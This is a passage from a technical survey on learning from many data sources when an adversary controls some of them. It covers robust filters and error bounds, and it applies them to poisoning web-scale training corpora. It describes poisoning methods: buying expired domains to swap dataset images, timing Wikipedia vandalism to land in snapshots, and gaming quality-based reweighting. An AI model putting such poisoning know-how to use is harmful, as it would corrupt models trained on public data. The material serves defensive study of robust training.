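Fast versions exist for two kinds of problem. In the first, the domain is discrete with a manageable number of outcomes, and the variance search works directly. In the second, the domain is a line and the events are unions of at most r intervals. For this case, Jain and Orlitsky divide the line into 2r√n/β cells that each hold the same share of the pooled data, treat each cell as one outcome and run the discrete filter. With r = 5, n = 100 and β = 0.1, this gives 1,000 cells. The method requires about √n/β times as many batches, or 100 times as many in this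 example.

Learning the probabilities of unions of intervals is enough to learn any distribution with a simple shape. Suppose the target is a histogram with a few steps or, more generally, consists of s pieces that each follow a polynomial of degree d. The curves of two such distributions can cross only a limited number of times, so the region where one lies above the other is a union of at most about 2sd intervals. The two distributions differ most on that region, so a learner who accurately estimates the probability of every union of that many intervals can accurately estimate the whole distribution. Many familiar distributions, including bell curves and their mixtures, are close to this form.

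In 2019, Chen and colleagues were the first to use such knowledge against a batch-level adversary. An event on a line of k outcomes can be written as a sequence of +1s and −1s, and if the event is a union of few intervals, the sequence changes sign only a few times. They showed that such sequences have few non-zero terms when written in Haar wavelets, a set of step-shaped functions of different widths. This let them replace the limit on sign changes with a condition that an optimization program can handle. The number of batches needed then grew only as a power of log k, but to get within √log(1/β) of the floor, the algorithm's running time had to grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

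The 2020 version by Chen and colleagues combines the wavelets with Jain and Orlitsky's variance comparison and runs in polynomial time. It lowers batches' weights instead of deleting batches outright. All batches start with equal weight, and in each round the algorithm multiplies a batch's weight by 1 − (its score / the highest score). The highest-scoring batch drops to zero, and each of the others loses a fraction of its weight proportional to its score. Chen and colleagues proved that each round takes more weight from false batches than from honest ones, and there can be at most m rounds. The algorithm also skips the rounding step, because it can compute scores from a blend of events as well as from a single event.

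This version needs about s²d² log³(k)/β² batches, compared with k/β² for an arbitrary distribution. For k = 1,000,000 outcomes, log³(k) is about 2,600, so a simple shape requires much less data. Jain and Orlitsky's interval method needs about sd√n/β³ batches. This number grows with the batch size n but doesn't depend on k, so the method also works for continuous quantities. Neither method extends to shapes in many dimensions.

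### Tests on synthetic data

Jain and Orlitsky tested their 2019 filter on simulated batches and compared it with plain pooling and with an "oracle" that averages only the honest batches. They tried false distributions at various distances from the true one and reported the filter's worst result. False batches did the most damage at intermediate distances, because those far from the true distribution were easy to detect and those very close to it did little harm.

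One set of experiments used 200 possible outcomes, 1,000 samples per batch and 80,000 honest batches, with β as high as 0.49. At low β the filter was about as accurate as the oracle, and its error grew roughly in proportion to β. At β = 0.4, with the total number of samples fixed, the error fell roughly as 1/√n as the batch size n increased. With more batches, the oracle's error kept falling while the filter's levelled off, consistent with the error floor. Each run took a fraction of a second on a laptop.

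Chen and colleagues used far fewer batches. In one test, they used a few dozen honest batches of 1,000 samples each, with an adversary controlling 40 per cent of all batches, on domains of 4 to 128 outcomes. When error was measured on unions of a few intervals, their algorithm did about as well as the oracle. It beat the oracle when the true distribution was a histogram with five steps, because they rounded the algorithm's output to a histogram but left the oracle's average as it was. An oracle that also used knowledge of the distribution's shape would presumably have done at least as well as the algorithm.

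Their algorithm was also much slower, taking roughly 7 to 10 minutes for 128 outcomes. In 53 of 480 trials, the optimization software returned an invalid matrix, so they stopped early and used the current estimate. They say this made little difference to the results.

In both sets of experiments, the adversary drew its batches from a false distribution. The model lets the adversary do much more, such as use the balanced mix from Qiao and Valiant's proof. The filters worked far better in these tests than their proved constants suggest, but the tests don't show how well they would work against the strongest adversary. The domains were also small. A language model's vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens, so the filter's matrix would have ten billion entries, and the learner would need a separate estimate for every context in which a token can occur.

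### When most sources are dishonest

All these algorithms rely on honest batches outnumbering false ones, which is no longer the case when the honest share of sources, α = 1 − β, is below one half. If α is 0.2, for example, the adversary can split its sources into four groups, each as large as the honest one, and have each group draw samples from its own invented distribution. The learner then sees five equally convincing groups. Larger batches make the groups easier to tell apart but don't help the learner identify the honest one.

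The learner can still return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth, an approach called list-decodable learning. The list needs about 1/α entries, or five in the example. Someone with other information, such as a small amount of trusted data, can then pick the right entry. Qiao and Valiant left this case open for discrete distributions and suggested that a variant of their tensor method might work.

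*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression on batches of data when most batches may be bad. Each sample consists of d input numbers X and an outcome y, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of standard deviation σ. The learner's task is to estimate the weights. The paper's motivating example is a film recommendation system in which each user rates only a few films and most users may be unreliable.

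If each batch has many more than d samples, the problem is easy, because a learner can estimate the weights well from any single honest batch. With one sample per batch, the running time of known algorithms grows exponentially with a power of 1/α, and there is evidence that this is unavoidable. Between these extremes, knowing which samples come from the same batch saves computing time and improves accuracy. A 2023 algorithm by Das, Jain, Kong and Sen runs in polynomial time with batches of about 1/α samples. It returns a list of about 1/α² candidates, the best of which has error about σ/√(αn).

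Diakonikolas and colleagues shortened the list to about 1/α, the best possible length, and reduced the required batch size and the error. For any fixed c > 0, batches of about α^(−c) samples are enough, and the error is about σα^(−c/2)/√n. The omitted constants and the number of batches needed both grow as c shrinks, so the gain appears only when honest sources are very rare.

Their algorithm refines a list of guesses in rounds:

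- For each batch, it averages the product of outcome and inputs. In an honest batch, this average equals the true weights plus noise, provided the inputs are suitably scaled.
- It looks for clusters among these averages and gets about 1/α candidates, one of which removes at least half of the remaining error.
- For each candidate, it subtracts the predicted outcomes from the data and repeats the procedure on what is left.

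Each round multiplies the length of the list, so the algorithm has to prune it. It keeps a candidate only if that candidate fits some group of about αm batches better than almost any distant candidate does. Two distant candidates can't both be the better fit for the same batch, so their groups hardly overlap, and there is room for only about 1/α such groups.

The improvement over the 2023 algorithm comes from stronger assumptions about the honest inputs. A learner that uses only their variance must allow for honest averages far from the true weights, so false clusters at the same distance can go undetected. Diakonikolas and colleagues also assume limits on higher moments, which are averages of higher powers such as the fourth or sixth. These limits make large deviations much rarer. Bell curves and many similar distributions satisfy them, but inputs with frequent extreme values may not.

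## How far a learned classifier can be moved

Learning a classifier requires much less information than learning the full distribution of the data. To choose between two spam filters, a learner only has to know how often each one is wrong, which depends on the probabilities of a few events. A learner that keeps track of sources can limit the adversary's effect on the classifier's error to about β/√n, or to about β/n if honest labels contain no mistakes. If it pools the data instead, it can't get below an error proportional to β.

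### From events to errors

The risk r_p(h) of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels an input, such as an email, drawn with its correct label from the distribution p. Its excess risk is r_p(h) minus the lowest risk of any classifier in the class.

Jain and Orlitsky consider an event for each classifier h in the class and each combination of predicted and true labels, such as "h marks the message as spam, but its label is 'not spam'". Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions p and q give to any of these events. A classifier can err in two ways, by marking good mail as spam or by letting spam through. The probability of each error differs by at most D between p and q, so the risk of any classifier differs by at most 2D.

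Suppose the learner has an estimate q of the true distribution p. It picks h_q, the best classifier according to q, while the truly best one is h_p. Three steps then limit the true risk of h_q:

r_p(h_q) ≤ r_q(h_q) + 2D ≤ r_q(h_p) + 2D ≤ r_p(h_p) + 4D

The first and last steps each change the distribution but keep the classifier the same, which changes its risk by at most 2D. The middle step holds because h_q has the lowest risk under q. The excess risk is therefore at most 4D, which is Jain and Orlitsky's Lemma 6.

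Their corruption-score filter already keeps D small for any family of events with a finite VC dimension V. The learner runs the filter on these events, pools the remaining batches and picks the classifier with the fewest errors. By Jain and Orlitsky's Theorem 7, for β up to 0.4 and with about V log(n/β)/β² batches, the excess risk is at most of order

β√(log(1/β)/n)

A richer class of classifiers requires more batches but doesn't raise this limit. The filter is too slow for most classes. The interval method makes it fast for rules that pick out at most r intervals on a line, such as "flag temperatures below 35 or above 38 degrees".

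### Trusting sources that agree with most others

Konstantinov and colleagues compare whole sources with each other instead of checking one event at a time. Their measure is the discrepancy between two datasets, the largest difference in error rate that any classifier in the class shows between them:

disc(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = max over h of |r̂ᵢ(h) − r̂ⱼ(h)|

Here r̂ᵢ(h) is the share of samples in Sᵢ that h gets wrong. Two users' mail can have a discrepancy of zero even if they have no messages in common. If the discrepancy is small, replacing one dataset with the other hardly changes any classifier's error rate, so it does little harm to the choice of classifier.

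The learner then works as follows:

1. Choose a margin s such that, with high probability, every classifier's error rate on every honest source is within s of its true risk. For n samples, s is about √(V/n), leaving out logarithmic factors.
2. Trust a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is no more than 2s.
3. Pool the trusted sources and pick the classifier with the fewest errors.

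Any two honest sources are within 2s of each other, and honest sources are in the majority, so the learner trusts all of them. There are too few false sources for one to be trusted on the support of the others alone, so any false source the learner trusts must be within 2s of at least one honest source. That honest source is within s of the truth, so the false source's error rate for any classifier is off by at most 3s.

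At most a fraction β of the trusted sources are false, so together they shift a classifier's pooled error rate by at most 3βs. This can make the chosen classifier look better than it is and the best one look worse, so the adversary adds at most 6βs to the excess risk. Including the chance error from the honest data, the excess risk is at most of order

1/√((1−β)mn) + β/√n

for a fixed class of classifiers and without logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual error from learning on all the honest data. The second is β times the error from learning on a single source. An honest user with n messages would have an error of about 1/√n alone, so joining a pool pays off even if a few members are hostile. The adversary's term is no larger than the ordinary chance error as long as β is below about 1/√m, or 100 false sources out of 10,000.

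Unlike Jain and Orlitsky's filter, this rule doesn't require knowing β, and it works with few sources. But its adversarial term grows with √V, because a false source can go undetected if it deviates no more than the largest chance deviation that any classifier shows on an honest source. Jain and Orlitsky avoid this by examining each event across all the sources, which requires many more sources.

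Konstantinov and colleagues do not consider computing time. With two labels, finding the discrepancy between two datasets is an ordinary training problem. The learner flips the labels in one dataset, merges it with the other, and finds the classifier with the fewest errors, then repeats this with the roles exchanged. With 10,000 sources, however, the learner has about 50 million pairs to compare.

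### An adversary who chooses its sources

The rate above holds against a fixed-set adversary. Against a flexible-set adversary, who chooses its sources after reading all the data, Konstantinov and colleagues prove a weaker rate:

1/√((1−β)mn) + β^(1/4)/√n

For β = 0.01, β^(1/4) is about 0.32, so the adversary's term is 32 times as large as before. The increase comes from having to cover every set of sources that the adversary might leave untouched. The number of such sets grows exponentially with m, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more sources.

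Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the fourth root is an artefact of their proof, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose each source tosses a coin n times, and the adversary takes over the one per cent of sources with the most heads. These sources lie about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so removing them lowers the overall share of heads by about 0.027 standard deviations. Replacing them with batches equally far below the average lowers it by about as much again. Choosing which sources to corrupt therefore roughly doubles the damage, which is far less than a 32-fold increase.

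For single samples, Kearns and Li's error floor is β/(1−β). When the adversary can choose which samples to replace, as in the model of Bshouty and colleagues, the floor is 2β, higher by roughly the same factor of two. The advantage comes from removing honest data, since an adversary who can only add false samples gains nothing essential from seeing the honest ones first, as *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) explains.

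For fast algorithms, the gap can be larger. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* gives two results for single samples. If a fast algorithm can learn a class under every input distribution despite Kearns and Li's adversary, another fast algorithm can do so despite Bshouty and colleagues' stronger adversary at the same β, with an error higher by about β. But for some classes with a known input distribution, the share of corrupted samples that fast algorithms can tolerate is arbitrarily many times larger with Kearns and Li's adversary than with the stronger one, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

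### Why merged training fails

Merged training means pooling all the samples and ignoring which source they came from. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind is safe, even if it uses a robust training method on the pool and the adversary is only of the fixed-set kind. For any class with two classifiers that agree on one input and disagree on another, the adversary can force a risk above

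β/(8(1−β))

with probability greater than 1/20, although some classifier in the class makes no mistakes at all.

The proof creates the same kind of tie as Kearns and Li's disputed message, but uses only the adversary's own sources. The disputed input makes up a share β/(2(1−β)) of honest data. Honest sources supply (1−β)mn samples, so about βmn/2 of these are copies of the disputed input, all with the correct label. The adversary has βmn samples, normally enough to add a wrongly labelled copy for every correct one. It fills the rest of its samples with correctly labelled copies of the other input, so the pool looks the same whichever classifier is right.

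A wrong guess results in a risk of β/(2(1−β)), four times the risk in the theorem. The theorem's figures are low because they also cover very small datasets, where the adversary may run out of samples. With plenty of data, the adversary almost never runs out, and the learner guesses wrong at least half the time for one of the two possible answers.

This adversary never alters an honest source, and the trust rule can stop it. Limiting the adversary to its own sources does not help a learner that ignores the source labels, so the protection must come from the labels.

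For example, suppose 1,000 mail users each supply 1,000 labelled messages, and an adversary controls 100 of the users. Two spam filters disagree only about one advert, which is spam and makes up 5.6 per cent of honest mail. The honest users supply about 50,000 copies labelled "spam". The adversary supplies 50,000 copies labelled "not spam" and 50,000 ordinary messages. The two filters then tie, making equally many errors on the merged data, and a learner that picks the wrong one will misfile 5.6 per cent of honest mail. If the adversary sent only copies of the advert labelled "not spam", it could force a tie even if the advert made up 11.1 per cent of honest mail.

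The trust rule handles this attack easily. For two filters and a 5 per cent chance of failure, a standard bound on chance variation gives a margin s of 0.077, so the learner trusts sources whose discrepancy from most others is at most 0.155. The correct filter makes no errors on honest users' mail but disagrees with the labels on half of each false user's messages. The discrepancy between false and honest users is therefore 0.5, and the learner drops all 100 false users.

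The adversary can instead stay below the threshold by putting at most 154 mislabelled adverts in each source. That gives it at most 15,400 mislabelled copies against 50,000 correctly labelled ones, so the learner still chooses the right filter. The adversary can force a tie only if the advert makes up about 1.7 per cent of honest mail or less. Konstantinov and colleagues' theorem guarantees an excess risk below 5 per cent for these numbers.

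### Why more sources do not remove the floor

Adding more sources is not enough to eliminate the adversary's effect. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, for any number of sources and any learner, a fixed-set adversary can force a risk above β/(8n) with probability greater than 1/20, even when some classifier in the class is perfect.

In the proof, the disputed input is so rare that few honest sources contain it. If its share of the data is β/(2n), at most about βm/2 sources contain it on average. The adversary copies each honest source that contains the input and flips only the label on that input. The learner therefore receives pairs of sources that are identical except for this label, and it can't determine which of the two is false.

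Doubling the number of sources at the same β doubles the number of these pairs and does not help the learner. Larger batches help because more honest sources then contain the disputed input, and eventually the adversary has too few sources to contradict them all. More sources would also help if the number of false ones stayed the same, since β would then fall.

### Noisy and noise-free labels

The trust rule limits the adversary's effect to about β/√n, while the floor just described is β/n. With 10,000 samples per source, the first is 100 times the second. Most of this gap depends on whether honest labels contain mistakes.

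*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* cites the known result that a slow search for the classifier that agrees with the most samples achieves an error proportional to β against a sample-level adversary. The same idea works with whole sources if the learner picks the classifier that contradicts the fewest sources, where a classifier contradicts a source if it gets even one of that source's samples wrong.

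The correct classifier contradicts no honest source, so it contradicts at most βm sources, and the chosen classifier can't contradict more than that. If the chosen classifier has error rate ε, it contradicts an honest source with probability 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ. With many sources, this probability can be at most about β/(1−β), so for small β the error rate is at most about β/n, the same order as the floor.

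In the mail example, all 100 false users can contradict the correct filter, while every honest user who received the advert contradicts the wrong one. More than 100 honest users will have received the advert if it makes up at least about one in 8,500 messages.

| Learner | Largest share of mail that the adversary can put in doubt |
|---|---|
| Merged training | 11.1% |
| Trust rule, then pooling | 1.7% |
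| Counting contradicted sources | 0.012% |

Counting contradictions fails when honest labels are noisy, because even the best classifier contradicts nearly every source. Suppose users disagree about the advert, and the probability that a user labels it "spam" is either slightly above or slightly below one half. If every message is this advert, choosing the right filter is equivalent to telling Qiao and Valiant's two coins apart. Their adversary can hide a gap of β/√(2n) between the coins, and choosing the wrong filter increases the risk by exactly this gap. With β = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the excess risk is about 0.2 per cent, roughly 19 times the limit for noise-free labels.

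For noisy labels, the right order is therefore β/√n, and Jain and Orlitsky's Theorem 7 matches it up to a factor of √log(1/β). Konstantinov and colleagues' upper bound depends on n in the same way but has an extra factor of about √V. For noise-free labels, the right order is β/n, and their lower bound is tight up to a constant.

In intermediate cases, where the noisy advert makes up only part of the mail and the best filter has risk r, the same construction forces an excess risk of about β√(r/n). This falls as labels become cleaner, until r is about 1/n and an honest source contains about one mistake. For smaller r, the lower bound of order β/n applies instead.

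Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, studied the case where labels are noise-free but honest sources may supply different kinds of input. The learner can choose how much data to draw from each source and must give every honest source an accurate classifier of its own. The lowest possible error is of order βV/n, where n is the average number of samples per source. The factor V appears because a single honest source may hold all the useful information about some inputs, and every false source can pose as that source.

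Qiao also gave an algorithm that needs close to the minimum amount of data, but it has to search for a large group of sources whose labels a single classifier fits perfectly. This search is at least as hard as finding a large group of people in a network who all know each other, a problem with no known fast solution. Qiao conjectured that no fast algorithm can keep most of the savings from sharing data once there are more than a few adversaries.

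### Comparison with Byzantine-robust training

Engineers face a similar problem when they spread training over many machines. In each round, every machine computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error on its own data. A central machine combines the gradients and updates the model. Some machines may be "Byzantine", meaning they can send anything.

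Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, replaced the average of the gradients with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each coordinate. The trimmed mean's error is about β/√n + 1/√(mn), where m is now the number of machines, and they proved that no method can do better in general. The median adds a term of order 1/n but doesn't require an upper limit on β.

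In one experiment, Yin and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits among 40 machines. Two of them trained on false labels, with each digit y replaced by 9 − y. The test accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent with averaging, but only to 87.2 per cent with the median. The two machines followed the protocol and corrupted only their data, so this was data poisoning, the kind of attack relevant to training corpora.

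Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, proved a rate of the same form for classifiers with many classes and many possible input features, only a few of which matter. The rate grows only logarithmically with the number of features. This matters for large models because *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that trimming each coordinate separately can raise the error by a factor of √d for d parameters.

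These rates resemble Konstantinov and colleagues', but they don't always measure the same kind of error. Yin and colleagues' main result measures the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones, not the excess risk. The algorithms are practical, but their guarantees require conditions on the loss function, such as smoothness, that the trust rule doesn't need.

Byzantine machines are also more powerful than poisoned sources, because they can watch the training and change their messages in response. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model's loss can change when one honest sample changes. This sensitivity limits the gap between the model's performance on training data and on new data. Poisoned data add a term of order β/(1−β) to the sensitivity. Byzantine machines can add a term of order √(β/(1−β))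 when they make up at least a third of the total, and an even larger one as their share approaches one half. For shares below a third, the paper proves the square root only as an upper limit. Web publishers have to write their pages before training starts, so the limits for poisoned data apply to a corpus.

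## What would count as a batch in a web corpus

The source is obvious when data comes from phones, but less clear in a web corpus. A blog post belongs to a page, a blog, a blogging platform and usually a named dataset, and any of these could count as the source. Depending on the choice, a batch can hold a few hundred tokens or several trillion.

The theory needs batches with three properties: an attacker who controls a batch controls everything in it, that control doesn't extend to other batches, and the learner can tell where each batch begins and ends.

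### From documents to datasets

The smallest unit that could count as a batch is the document, with its tokens as samples. *Olmo 3* reports a pool, before the final mix was chosen, of 9.67 billion web documents with 8.14 trillion tokens, or about 840 tokens per document. Document boundaries are easy to see, but anyone who can publish one document can usually publish a thousand, and the theory would treat these as a thousand separate sources.

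A page, meaning a web address, can change over time, so its batch would be the versions that successive crawls captured. Deduplication removes the versions that barely changed, so very few are often left.

The next units up from the page are the host, such as en.wikipedia.org, and the registered domain, such as wikipedia.org, which is the part of the name that somebody pays for. The learner can read both off the page's address. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that the month's Common Crawl archive holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts and 33.1 million registered domains, an average of 53 pages per host and 65 per registered domain.

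The owner, a person or organisation, is the closest match to a phone user, but a web address doesn't reveal its owner. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic websites, warns that a host is not an institution and that counting institutions would require merging related subdomains. The University of Oxford's domain had 1,245 hosts in a recent crawl. One owner can also hold many domains with unrelated names.

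A hosting platform has the opposite problem, because many owners share one registered domain. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to searching the crawl's index, notes that the registered domain blogspot.com covers every blog on Google's Blogger service. In Common Crawl's statistics for December 2025, blogspot.com had 19.4 million pages on 243,824 hosts.

The largest unit that could count as a batch is the curated dataset. The final *Olmo 3* mix contains six, ranging from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, with 2.5 billion tokens, to Common Crawl, with 4.5 trillion. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web* that two other corpora, FineWeb and DCLM, use Common Crawl as their only source. If each dataset is a batch, these corpora have only one, so it makes no sense to speak of an honest majority of batches.

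| Batch | Number of batches (m) | Batch size (n) | β is the share of... | Can the learner see the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 9.67 billion | about 840 tokens | documents the attacker wrote | Yes |
| Page | about 2 billion per crawl | number of distinct versions | addresses the attacker controls | Yes |
| Host | 40.2 million | 53 pages on average | hosts the attacker controls | Yes |
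| Registered domain | 33.1 million | 65 pages on average | domains the attacker controls | Yes |
| Owner | unknown | unknown | owners who are hostile | Rarely |
| Hosting platform | unknown | up to 19.4 million pages | platforms the attacker controls | Partly |
| Curated dataset | 6, or just 1 | 2.5 billion to 4.5 trillion tokens | datasets the attacker controls | Yes |

The best unit depends on the attack. Someone who opens a free blog controls one host on blogspot.com, but breaking into Blogger would give an attacker control of all 243,824. A vandal on Wikipedia controls a few articles for a few minutes, so neither the host nor the registered domain fits that attack.

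### A few huge sources and millions of tiny ones

The theory assumes that all batches have the same size, but websites vary widely in size. *OmniCorpus* (2024), which describes a corpus of web pages with images, counts 16 million domains with an average of 137 documents each and a median of 4. In a cleaned Common Crawl sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues found about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer.

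These numbers also depend on the size of the crawl. A larger crawl collects more pages from the same website, which increases n.

The share of the largest source varies even more between corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that no domain made up as much as 0.05 per cent of C4, a filtered crawl, whereas arxiv.org made up more than 12 per cent of RedPajama, which combines several curated sources. In Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, blogspot.com had 0.89 per cent of the pages, wikipedia.org had 0.20 per cent, and every other domain had less than 0.1 per cent. Common Crawl cautions that popular domains tend to be underrepresented because it tries not to overload servers and obeys websites' requests not to be crawled.

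For nearly fair coins, the floor is about β/(2√n), compared with β/2 for a learner that ignores sources. If documents within a domain were independent, keeping track of domains would lower the floor by a factor of about 12 at the average domain size of 137 documents, but only by a factor of 2 at the median size of 4. A calculation based on the average would therefore overstate the protection from a typical domain by a factor of about six.

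The learner could make the batches equal by taking four documents from every domain that has at least four. In *OmniCorpus*, this would keep at most 64 million of roughly 2.2 billion documents, or 3 per cent. The learner could instead take 1,000 documents from each of the 18,500 large domains that Wettig and colleagues counted. This would lower the floor by a factor of about 32, but there would be so few batches that chance error would exceed the floor unless β was above about 0.7 per cent. More importantly, the learner would learn what text on large websites is like, which may differ from text on the rest of the web.

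### Three ways to count the adversary's share

When batches are the same size, β is the same whether one counts sources, documents or tokens. On the web, these three values of β can differ by orders of magnitude.

An attacker who controlled blogspot.com would have one of 33 million registered domains but nearly 1 per cent of all pages, a share about 300,000 times as large. An attacker with 331,000 single-page domains would have 1 per cent of the domains but only about 0.015 per cent of the pages.

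A source's share of documents can also differ from its share of tokens, because documents vary in length. In *RefinedGAW*, the most prolific host of ordinary web pages supplied 0.09 per cent of the documents and 9.3 per cent of the tokens. In the *Olmo 3* pool, academic PDFs made up 1 per cent of the documents and 10 per cent of the tokens.

Whether the attacker's share of tokens or of domains matters more depends on how the learner combines its data. Ordinary language-model training gives each token about the same weight, so the attacker benefits from long documents and large websites. Giving every domain equal weight would remove this advantage but make cheap, nearly empty domains worth buying. At an assumed price of $10 a year each, 331,000 domains would cost $3.3 million a year, which a government could afford but a prankster probably could not.

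Unequal sizes also strengthen an adversary who can choose which sources to corrupt. Half of the tokens from web pages in *RefinedGAW* come from 37 hosts. An attacker who controlled these hosts would control a negligible share of the sources, but β measured in tokens would be one half, where the theory offers no protection.

In principle, learning can still work when sources differ in size. Suppose some sources supply 4 independent samples and others 10,000, all from the same distribution, and the adversary controls 1 per cent of each group. Using only the small sources gives an error floor of about 0.0025, while using only the large ones gives 0.00005. If there are enough large sources, the learner can rely on them. The adversary then needs a larger share of the large sources to defeat this strategy, because it must hide the difference between the two coins in that group too. But relying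 on the large sources works only if they have the same distribution as the small ones, and a personal blog and an online shop don't.

### Attacks that take over a whole source

The closest real counterpart to a batch-level adversary is someone who buys an expired domain. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image datasets that their maintainers publish as lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

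Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains that were for sale and ranked them by the number of listed images per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 was enough to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. $1,000 would have bought control of between about 0.01 and 0.6 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but one was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

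The ranking exploits unequal batch sizes. LAION-400M spans 5.6 million domains, averaging about 73 images each. If a domain costs $10, $60 buys six, or about one in every million domains. These six would hold one in every 10,000 images, roughly 100 times their share of the domains.

To see whether such a small share could do harm, Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a model that matches images with text. In 60 per cent of cases, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label they intended. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag a harmless image as explicit in 90 per cent of cases.

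This attack fits the model well if the registered domain is the batch. The buyer controls everything the domain serves and nothing on other domains. The buyer is weaker than the theory's adversary in two respects. The captions are part of the published list, so the buyer can't change them, and the buyer can take over only domains that are for sale.

Their other attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but dataset builders download periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it. The snapshot process started on known dates and went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. About a third of corrections took longer than an hour. From this, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of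 English articles. They made no edits themselves and acknowledged that bans and editing limits would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1 to 25 per cent.

If each article is a batch, the attacker again takes over whole sources, at least when they replace the entire text. If all of Wikipedia is one batch, the attacker has changed 6.5 per cent of an otherwise honest source, which the model rules out.

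### What has changed since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. Anyone downloading the images can use the hashes to discard any that have changed. But this also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three later datasets did not include hashes.

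The expired-domain attack works differently for text, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. Buying a domain after a crawl doesn't change the stored copy, so the attacker has to own the domain when the crawler visits. That can be a later visit, since about two thirds of the pages in the August 2026 crawl were at addresses that earlier crawls had visited.

Wikipedia now makes up a tiny part of large corpora. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.067 per cent of the documents available for *Olmo 3*, compared with 97 per cent for Common Crawl. An attacker who reached 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's articles would therefore reach only about 0.004 per cent of all documents. But a successful edit can last a long time. The *Olmo 3* developers published in December 2025 but used a Wikipedia snapshot from March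 2023.

Common Crawl is harder to protect. Carlini and colleagues note that it has no trusted earlier copy to compare against and no curator who can spot malicious edits, and that an honest website may change its pages completely. They suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different websites. This resembles the trust rule of Konstantinov and colleagues, which accepts a source only if it agrees with most others. Graf and colleagues studied poisoning through comments on other people's websites, which doesn't involve taking over a source.

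### How pipelines lose track of sources

Developers start with good source labels, since Common Crawl's index records the host of every page. Standard corpus preparation then makes these labels less meaningful, and training doesn't use them.

Filtering changes the size of each batch. The *Olmo 3* developers filtered some pages by source, removing those whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult websites. Their other filters looked at the text of one document at a time. Graf and colleagues observe that current pipelines mostly work this way and aren't designed to find adversarial text. Such a filter can't detect that a website is unusual as a whole if each of its pages looks acceptable, although the batch algorithms use this kind of evidence.

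Deduplication can change which website counts as a document's source. When the *Olmo 3* developers found nearly identical documents, some on different domains, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. If a website copied a newspaper article and the crawler visited the copy last, the article stayed in the corpus under the copier's address. The developers also deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within documents, keeping at least one copy of each, which removed 14 per cent of the text. A document could therefore lose passages because other websites had published the same text.

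Deduplication also removes evidence of agreement. If 1,000 honest websites carry the same correct statement in the same words and one hostile website contradicts it, the corpus may be left with one document on each side. Whether the 1,000 copies should count as 1,000 votes is debatable, since many websites copy from each other, but after deduplication the learner can no longer take the number of copies into account.

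Next, the developers sorted the web documents by topic and quality into 480 groups. These groups are large and easy to observe, but they make poor batches because an attacker can write pages on any topic and so put a little poison into many groups without controlling any of them. Within each group, the attacker is a sample-level adversary. Wettig and colleagues, whose tool the developers used for the topics, had decided against sorting by web domain because there were far too many domains to balance.

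Reweighting changes β again. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, made up 0.37 per cent of the tokens in the *Olmo 3* pool but 2.56 per cent of the final mix. A poisoned page in FineMath would therefore have had, on average, about seven times as much weight in the mix as in the pool, while general web text lost some weight. The developers also repeated documents that their classifier rated highly, so an attacker who writes text that scores well can gain a larger share of the mix without publishing more.

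Finally, developers shuffle the documents and train the model on all of them together. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that with this merged training, the adversary can force an error proportional to β.

None of this requires discarding the labels. *RefinedGAW* keeps each document's host so that users can limit, reweight or exclude the dominant hosts, but keeping a label has little effect unless a training method uses it.

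### Which numbers can be measured

Once a developer has chosen a unit and a stage of the pipeline, they can count m directly, at least for documents, hosts, registered domains and datasets. The web's 33 million registered domains are plenty for a single yes-or-no question, since chance error falls below the floor once β exceeds about 0.02 per cent. But they are too few for learning a distribution over 100,000 possible next tokens, even for one context, because Jain and Orlitsky's filter would need more than a billion batches at β = 1 per cent.

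A developer can also count the nominal batch size n, though Common Crawl warns that the answer to how much of a website it has crawled is "a lot more complicated than you might think". The developer can't tell from a count of pages or tokens how many independent samples they are equivalent to.

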